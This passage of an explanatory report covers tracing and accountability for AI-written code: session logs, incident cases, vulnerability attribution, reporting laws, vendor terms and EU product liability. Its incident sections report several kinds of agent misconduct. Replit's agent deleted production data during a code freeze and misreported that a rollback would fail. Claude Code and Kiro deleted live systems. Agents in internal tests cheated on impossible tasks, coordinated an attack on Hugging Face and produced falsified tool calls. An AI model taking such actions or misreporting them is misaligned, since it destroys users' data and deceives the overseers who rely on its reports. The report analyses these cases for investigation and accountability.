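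Such logs are often incomplete. Of the sessions that Khan and K S studied, 19 of 45 lasted more than a day, and a viewer that loaded only the last two megabytes of each would miss 48.1% of the data. Even a complete log may not identify the faulty code. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) describes an analyst who used an AI application's log to rule out a model error and manipulated web pages, leaving a poisoned knowledge base as the suspected cause. To find the function call that had let the poisoned content in, the analyst had to search the source code, which contained 1,895 candidates.

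To learn why review missed the fault, the investigator can begin with the hosting platform. It might show that a colleague approved Lena's 120 lines within two minutes, commented only on a column name, and saw that all tests had passed. The session log might show that Claude had also written the tests and that none of the test orders was a refund, so the tests missed the same case as the code. No record shows whether the colleague thought about refunds, so the investigator has to ask. An Amazon engineer quoted in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) thought reviews often miss faults because people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

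The last step is to look for the same fault elsewhere. A text search finds exact copies of the filter, but not versions in which an agent renamed the variables. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that agents can follow a vulnerable pattern in existing code and so introduce new flaws. Kainan and Hershman's format has an optional field for the documents an agent worked from and their hashes. If the recorder had listed `sales_report.py` there, the shop could find every commit whose session had used the faulty version, regardless of the model.

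### Cases in which an agent did the damage

Lena's fault is in a commit, but the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 often had no faulty commit, because an agent did the harm by running a command. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of agent incidents and compared them with company post-mortems, security advisories and other detailed sources. They corrected 76 records, usually a number, a date or a model's name, and two conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Of the 199 incidents that fitted the study, 67 involved coding agents. In 21 of those, the agent had acted on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test one.

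In one such incident, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's agent, which builds software from conversation, during a freeze on all changes. The agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025). When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked at empty query results and run commands without permission, and that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and The Stack quoted Replit documentation stating that a rollback includes database changes.

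The agent's account was therefore wrong on a point that anyone could check. That is a good reason to doubt what it said about panicking, which can't be checked. Stronger evidence came from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. He announced that Replit would automatically separate the development and production databases. That fix suggests what the company thought had gone wrong, but Replit's logs are not public.

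Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by rebuilding the incident. They gave current models a repository whose tests used the live database, so running the tests to check a bug fix wiped 1,206 records. A control repository was identical except that its tests used a temporary database. The models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The experiment shows that a shared database is enough to produce this kind of loss even with newer models. It can't show which commands the agent ran in 2025, or why, because the researchers could not see Replit's logs.

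The loss of the DataTalks.Club course platform on 26 February 2026 is better documented, because its owner, Alexey Grigorev, published a post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a list of them in a state file. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began to build duplicates of existing systems. He stopped it, asked Claude to delete only the duplicates, and copied over an archive of the old Terraform folder. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and then ran `terraform destroy`. The command deleted everything on the old list, including 2.5 years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too, but Amazon's support staff found a snapshot and restored the database a day later.

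Three kinds of evidence agree. Claude's messages gave its reason for using the command, Amazon's systems recorded the request to delete everything, and the state file shows why "everything" included the live platform. The Git history would not have helped. The conversation also shifts blame toward Grigorev, because Claude had earlier advised him to keep the new site's setup separate and he had refused in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He calls the incident his own fault.

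Amazon's dispute with the *Financial Times* over outages shows how accounts of an incident can conflict when outsiders never see the evidence. In February 2026 the newspaper reported that a system at Amazon Web Services had failed for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, which summarises the report. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. It denied that a second reported incident had affected its cloud business. Amazon also said, according to The Stack, that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

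Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources appear to deny that Kiro deleted the environment in the December outage or that the permissions were too broad, but they disagree about which was the cause. Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion whoever attempted it, which supports Amazon's account. But an engineer with the same permissions might not have chosen to delete a working environment, and Amazon's new rule requiring peer review for production access suggests that it also saw the lack of a human check as part of the problem. Kiro's session log would show whether the engineer approved the deletion. Amazon wrote an internal report but never published it, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes, and the newspaper relied on four unnamed people.

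A second dispute began in March over failures of Amazon's shopping site. According to Nolan's 2026 article, an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and somebody deleted that reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon answered that only one recent incident had involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's explanation that an engineer had followed wrong advice, which an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. That cause seems related to AI, though Amazon can fairly say that no AI-written code was involved.

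If Amazon's explanation is right, even perfect line-by-line attribution would have marked the change as human-written, because the agent gave advice but wrote no code. Only the conversation log would connect the outage to the agent and the wiki page. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, presents the disputed cause as fact. Researchers who count incidents from such entries will repeat the error.

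After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, read messages and transcripts from the internal security tests in which the incident began. According to Wang and colleagues, METR found that agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat through an internal package repository and opened a message board there, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A company statement about "user error" could not have supplied that sequence of events. The records were not wholly reliable, however, as Kainan and Hershman report that an independent review found falsified tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

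### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI tools

Security researchers run the same kind of investigation in bulk. The Vibe Security Radar, a project at Georgia Tech, starts from public vulnerability databases and looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability. It runs blame on the lines the fix changed to find the commits that introduced them, then checks those commits for signs of about 40 AI tools, such as a co-author trailer or a bot's email address. Finally, it uses a language model to assess from the fix whether the AI-marked commit caused the flaw or only touched the same file.

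By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them rated critical or high, according to its dashboard. It had scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% had a fix commit, so the method could apply to at most about 11,200. The 78 cases are 0.7% of those 11,200 advisories.

That percentage is not the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused. The radar's founder, Hanqing Zhao, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the count was a lower bound, and that his team's failure to detect AI in the remaining cases does not mean that people wrote the code. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, he estimated that the true number was five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700. The estimate draws on projects like the AI assistant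 OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and relied heavily on AI-written code. Its developers had removed most traces of AI, so the radar could confirm only about 20 cases there. Any figure for how many of the other 280 came from AI is a guess, and OpenClaw may not be typical.

The monthly counts rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* puts the total for 2025 at about 18. The counts could have risen because AI-written code became more dangerous, because there was more of it, or because more of it carried a label. Claude Code accounts for the most cases, but Zhao attributes this mostly to the signature it always leaves, so the counts cannot be used to rank the tools by safety.

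*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searches the same kind of history for agents that helped fix vulnerabilities. It separates direct attribution from weaker evidence, such as a file of agent instructions in the repository. It calls its matches candidates because such a file does not prove that an agent wrote the fix. Any count of AI-caused flaws would benefit from the same caution.

### Finding the work of a faulty model version

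A recall query finds the changes that came from a model version now known to be faulty. The name comes from product recalls, but whereas every copy of a faulty Log4j version contains the flaw, a model makes a particular mistake in only some of its output. The query therefore gives a company a list of commits to recheck, most of which will probably be fine.

The query also needs a record that names the model version, which `Assisted-by: LLM` does not. Kainan and Hershman's format has a field for the exact version that ran, but both that field and the list of models are optional. A company that wants to run recall queries therefore has to make its gate reject records that omit them.

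The share of AI-written commits that carry a record matters more than the record's format. If a company has 10,000 commits, of which AI wrote 6,000, and 30% of the AI-written ones carry a record, a query can find 1,800 AI-written commits but misses 4,200. Those 4,200 make up 51% of the unlabelled commits, and people wrote the other 4,000. An investigator who assumed that a person wrote any given unlabelled commit would therefore be wrong about half the time. Researchers have found disclosure rates far lower than 30% in open-source projects.

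| Coverage | AI commits the query can reach | AI commits it misses | AI share of unlabelled commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 5,400 | 57% |
| 30% | 1,800 | 4,200 | 51% |
| 60% | 3,600 | 2,400 | 38% |
| 90% | 5,400 | 600 | 13% |
| 99% | 5,940 | 60 | 1.5% |

Suppose the faulty version wrote 500 of the 6,000. At 30% coverage, the query finds about 150 of them, which the company can recheck the same day. The other 350 are among the 8,200 unlabelled commits, so the records have cut the search by only 18%. This assumes that every model has the same coverage. If the faulty version ran only in a tool that labels its commits by default, the query might find nearly all 500. If it ran only in a tool that leaves no trace, the query would find none. The company can't tell from the 30% average which case it faces.

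Ordinary records can narrow the gap. If the company used the faulty version for only eight weeks of the year and merged commits at a steady rate, about 1,260 of the unlabelled commits date from that period, and all of the missing 350 are among them. Bills from the model's provider may show which teams used it. If the mistake has a recognisable form, such as a password written into the code, a scanner can find it without any record. Zhao makes the same point about attackers, who can take a pattern found in one AI-written program and search for it in thousands of others. The recall query is most useful for faults with no fixed wording, such as a missing permission check.

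It also assumes that only one model is at fault. When Wang and colleagues replicated incidents in which an agent had acted on the wrong target, all five models caused harm at similar rates, between 17% and 21%. In replications of incidents where an agent had ignored an explicit rule, the two GPT models caused no harm, while the Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models caused harm in 23% to 30% of sessions. There were only ten replications of the first kind and eight of the second, and they tested actions, not code. Still, a company that recalled one version's work after a wrong-target mistake would probably leave the same mistake in place wherever it had used another model.

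### Whether the law requires a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It counts four things as critical safety incidents:

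- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must happen in one of a few listed ways, such as the model helping with biological weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

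Faulty generated code almost never triggers this duty. The refund error falls far short, as do the losses at SaaStr and DataTalks.Club, which injured nobody. Even if a fault in generated code shut down a hospital's systems and a patient died, the developer would not have lost control of its model, because the model had written what somebody asked for, perhaps months earlier. The duty also falls on the model's developer, who may never hear of the fault, rather than on the company that shipped the code.

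From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. The deadline is shorter than California's, but the amended act largely follows California's definitions, so developers do not have to report ordinary faulty code.

The EU's AI Act is broader. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, defined to include those that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A power grid failure caused by generated code could arguably qualify, though the definition refers to an AI system's malfunction, and a model that wrote faulty code on request may not have malfunctioned in that sense.

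For most software, the relevant reporting duty is in the Cyber Resilience Act. Reports under the Act need not mention AI, so the authority would have no reason to ask whether the same model had introduced the same flaw into other manufacturers' products.

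## Who answers for AI-written code

Even if an investigation establishes that Claude wrote a faulty line, Lena asked for it and a colleague approved it, that may not settle who pays for the damage. The law generally puts the cost on the company that sells the software, and the AI vendors' contracts keep it there. The agent can't be made to pay because it has no legal personality and no money. In 2024, Air Canada came close to arguing that its website's chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger wrong advice about fares. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

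### The people and companies who could be liable

An employed developer like Lena seldom has to compensate outsiders for a mistake. Most legal systems make employers liable for negligence their employees commit at work, and the employer has more money to sue for. Lena answers to her employer, which can discipline or dismiss her. A volunteer who signs off a kernel patch takes responsibility for it mainly towards the project, so a stranger whose server crashes because of the patch has no obvious claim against the volunteer.

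Similarly, a colleague who reviews and approves Lena's 120 lines in two minutes may have broken the company's rules, but normally owes the duty to review to the company, not to its customers.

The employer and the seller are often the same company. Its customers can sue for breach of contract, though most software licences limit what they can recover. Anyone else would normally have to prove negligence (that the company failed to take reasonable care), and many courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. Provenance records matter a good deal in a negligence case because the dispute is about how the company worked. Logs of independent review and passing tests are evidence of care, while a log showing that nobody checked the agent's work is evidence against the company. In the refund example, the shop wrote the export for its own use, so it has no outside party to sue except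 perhaps the maker of the AI tool.

### What AI vendors promise

That claim would probably fail. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give the customer whatever rights Anthropic has in Claude's output and make the customer responsible for evaluating that output, "including where human review is appropriate". Anthropic supplies the output "as is". Neither side is liable to the other for lost profits or data, and each side's total liability is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

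Its competitors' terms are similar. A June 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". GitHub's older Copilot terms left customers with all responsibility for their code, including any suggestions they used, according to ConductAtlas' *Customer Responsibility for All Code*. ConductAtlas' *GitHub Copilot Product Terms* notes that GitHub replaced those terms for subscriptions that began or renewed on or after 5 March 2026.

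The main exception concerns copying. AI vendors offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them in court and pay the judgment if somebody claims that the output infringes intellectual property. Anthropic's indemnity covers paid use, and the 12-month cap does not apply to it. But it excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's changes to the output, combining the output with other technology, or material the customer supplied. GitHub covers only "unmodified suggestions", and only when the customer has set a filter to block code that matches public code. OpenAI also excludes claims where the customer disabled its safety features, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Service Terms* warn that code from Codex may be subject to open-source licences.

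These conditions give a company a reason to keep records. Suppose a rival sues the shop over `export.py`. If the disputed passage is in lines 1 to 40, a Git AI note and the session log can show that Claude wrote it and Lena didn't change it. If it is in lines 41 to 60, Anthropic could argue that Lena's edits created the resemblance, and only the original output would settle that. The indemnity doesn't cover lines 91 to 120, which Lena wrote. The log can also hurt the shop's case, for example if it shows that Lena pasted the rival's code into her prompt.

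Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires a customer that builds its own product on the Azure OpenAI service to test the product for reproduction of other people's work, keep the report, and hand it over if a claim arises. For code generation, the customer must also turn on a filter that detects protected code. The filter can either block such code or label it with its licence, and a customer that chooses labels must follow the licence. The customer must show that it has done all this when it asks for help. Trailers and Git notes would not be enough, because they do not record which filter was on at the time.

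The vendors promise nothing comparable for ordinary bugs, so under their contracts a company gains far more from documenting where code came from than from documenting whether it works.

### The EU's new product liability rules

A consumer harmed by faulty software in the EU will soon have a claim that no contract can remove. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May from 9 December.

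Liability under the directive is strict, so a manufacturer pays for damage caused by a defect even if it took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It does not cover Lena's wrong sales figures or the business database that Replit's agent deleted.

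A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. A company whose agents wrote every line of its app fits this definition. If the company is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Free software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in it.

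It is less clear whether the AI vendor shares the liability, and courts will have to decide. The directive also covers the maker of a defective component, which can be intangible, and a block of generated code inside an app looks like such a component. But the company that wrote the prompt and chose to ship the result seems a more natural maker of that block. The German medical-technology association BVMed (2026) says in a presentation that pure source code is not a product under Germany's bill, but that does not settle whether it can be a component.

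The vendor's position is worse if the agent itself does the damage. DataGuidance's *EU* points out that the directive's preamble counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers. If a coding agent deleted a hobbyist's family photos, the agent's maker could not rely on a liability cap in its terms of service.

### How a record could help or harm a seller

Suppose a company starts selling a photo-storage app to German households in January 2027. An AI agent wrote the function that removes duplicates, and the function compares file names and dates instead of the pictures. One customer, Jonas, has the same model of camera as his wife, so many of their photos share a name and a date. The app deletes 4,000 of them, and Jonas pays a recovery firm €900.

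Jonas has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions in the directive help him. The court presumes a defect if he shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. It also presumes a defect if he shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

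The company replies that Jonas deleted the photos himself. If Jonas's claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. That could include the session log. What happens next in the case depends on what happened to that log.

| The session log | Likely effect on Jonas's claim |
|---|---|
| Disclosed, and it contains the agent's warning that file names can repeat | He has strong evidence of the defect |
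| Disclosed, with passing tests on photos that share a name | The company has evidence against the defect |
| Kept, but the company refuses to disclose it | The court presumes the defect |
| Deleted after 30 days, before any dispute | Probably no presumption on this ground, since the company no longer has the log |

Deleting the log early could hurt the company, even though the last two rows seem to favour deletion because the directive penalises withholding evidence but contains no general duty to keep it. Jonas doesn't need the log if the court accepts that disappearing photos are an obvious malfunction. The company would then have to rebut the presumption with whatever it had kept, and those records would help it most if its product had actually worked. Injured people generally have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and their right can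 last ten years, so a log deleted after a month would be missing for nearly all of that time.

Evidence that the developer was careful would help much less here than in a negligence case. The company could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, but a test with two identically named photos would have exposed it. Jonas's claim does not depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the function.

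Whether AI wrote the code matters a little more once the company has paid its customers. If 2,000 customers each recover €900, the bill is €1.8 million. The company might use its records to show that Claude wrote the function, but if it had paid Anthropic €60,000 in the past year, the cap on Anthropic's liability would limit recovery to 3.3% of the loss. The company would also have to show that Anthropic broke some promise, which is hard for output sold "as is".

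### Which countries are ready

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the survey found no public movement in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain.

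Germany has since passed its new product liability law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave 8 October as the date of the parliamentary vote, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 9 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed the bill on 19 November, with a vote planned for 25 November. The proposed start date is 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the EU deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

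Delay matters because an individual normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the state has written it into national law. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to apply it to software if it covers only physical goods.

The national laws will also differ on evidence. The directive lets courts order disclosure in a form that is easy to understand. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported in August that Denmark's bill would let courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's would cover only how the company presents existing evidence. A Danish court could perhaps require a readable timeline of the sessions behind the duplicate remover. Somebody would have to check that timeline against the raw logs, because the AI-written summaries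 at Idaho National Laboratory left out so much.

A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have gone further on evidence in claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems as well as disclose it, and could have presumed a breach of duty if a company disobeyed. Coding agents would rarely have counted as high-risk. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. It defended the withdrawal when Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the proposal's return in October 2026, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. But the AI Act regulates how companies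 build and supply AI, and it gives Jonas no claim for his photos.

### Whether records make anyone accountable

The first reason to keep provenance records is to name an owner for the code. When a company blames "user error" and its critics blame the AI, as happened with Amazon's outage, a record of who approved the action narrows the dispute. A stored log also preserves the instructions given to the agent, which matters because an agent can't testify and the developer may have left the company by the time a customer sues. The log can protect employees too, for example by showing that a manager told Lena to skip the tests.

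It is unclear how much weight a court would give such a record, and neither *Thaler* nor *Doe v. GitHub* tested the point. In *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), litigator Michael Justus called automated attribution tools untested as evidence that code qualifies for copyright. The tools' disagreements over Lena's 20 edited lines would give an opposing lawyer ample grounds to challenge the record.

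A named person may also have approved code that they could not realistically check. Bhave and colleagues warn that agents can produce code faster than people can review it. Suppose a reviewer can carefully read 200 lines an hour for four hours a day, or 800 lines. If her team's agents send her 3,000 lines a day and she approves them all, she has read only about a quarter of them. When one of the other 2,200 lines fails, the record correctly shows that she approved it but misleadingly implies that someone checked it. Under strict liability, the company pays the customer whether or not she read the code, so the record of her approval mostly affects her own job. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

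Companies could reduce this problem by recording the conditions of the review as well as the approval. The record could name who set the reviewer's workload and who decided that some code could ship without a close reading. Most companies will be less willing to record those names than the approval.

Monitoring burdens staff even when nothing goes wrong. A session log contains a developer's half-formed ideas, basic questions and working hours. Under Anthropic's terms for individual accounts, an account opened with a work email address may become part of the employer's enterprise account, whose administrator may then be able to read its contents. European data protection law limits what employers may do with such data, and a German works council has a say before a company introduces technology that can monitor staff. Despite these protections, some developers will take questions they find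 embarrassing to a private chatbot.

The prospect of a lawsuit also discourages companies from writing things down. Reed Smith advises companies to prepare for wider disclosure under the directive and notes that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. Suppose the photo company's engineers write a report saying that agents keep misjudging duplicates and that the company has known this since spring. The report would help them fix the app, but a cautious manager may prefer that nobody write it because the next claimant will ask for it.

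### Safe harbours and limits on use

A safe harbour protects companies that meet set conditions from liability or penalties. Ohio passed one for data breaches in 2018, giving companies that follow a recognised security framework a defence against some lawsuits. A similar rule for code could protect a company that kept complete, signed records and had an independent person review each change.

A safe harbour would encourage record-keeping, but it could reward paperwork that nobody used. The reviewer who read a quarter of her queue would satisfy the conditions. It would also shift the loss to customers like Jonas. Member states could not apply such a rule to claims under the Product Liability Directive, which forbids national laws that limit or exclude liability to the injured person. In the EU, a safe harbour could cover regulatory fines, or perhaps negligence claims, but not strict liability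 claims under the directive.

Limits on use seem more promising because they leave the injured person's rights alone. American patient safety law offers a model. Since 2005, it has kept a hospital's analysis of its own errors out of most lawsuits if the hospital prepares the analysis for a registered safety organisation, while the patient's original medical record stays available to the court. A similar rule for software would let claimants see the session logs but not the engineers' later report on the duplicate remover. Claimants would lose a useful document, but without the protection the engineers might not write it.

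The equivalent for staff is a rule that lets employers open raw logs to investigate an incident or carry out an audit, but forbids using them to rank developers. Git AI lets only the person who ran a session read its raw log, which protects privacy better but doesn't work when that person has left or is under suspicion. Giving a works council or an outside auditor a second key would be a reasonable compromise.

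None of these protections covers a company that keeps no records. To cover such companies, lawmakers would need to impose a duty to retain logs for software that can injure people, with a presumption against any seller that cannot produce them. Companies would then also have to store any secrets left in the logs, possibly for ten years. The duty is easier to justify for a medical device than for a photo app.
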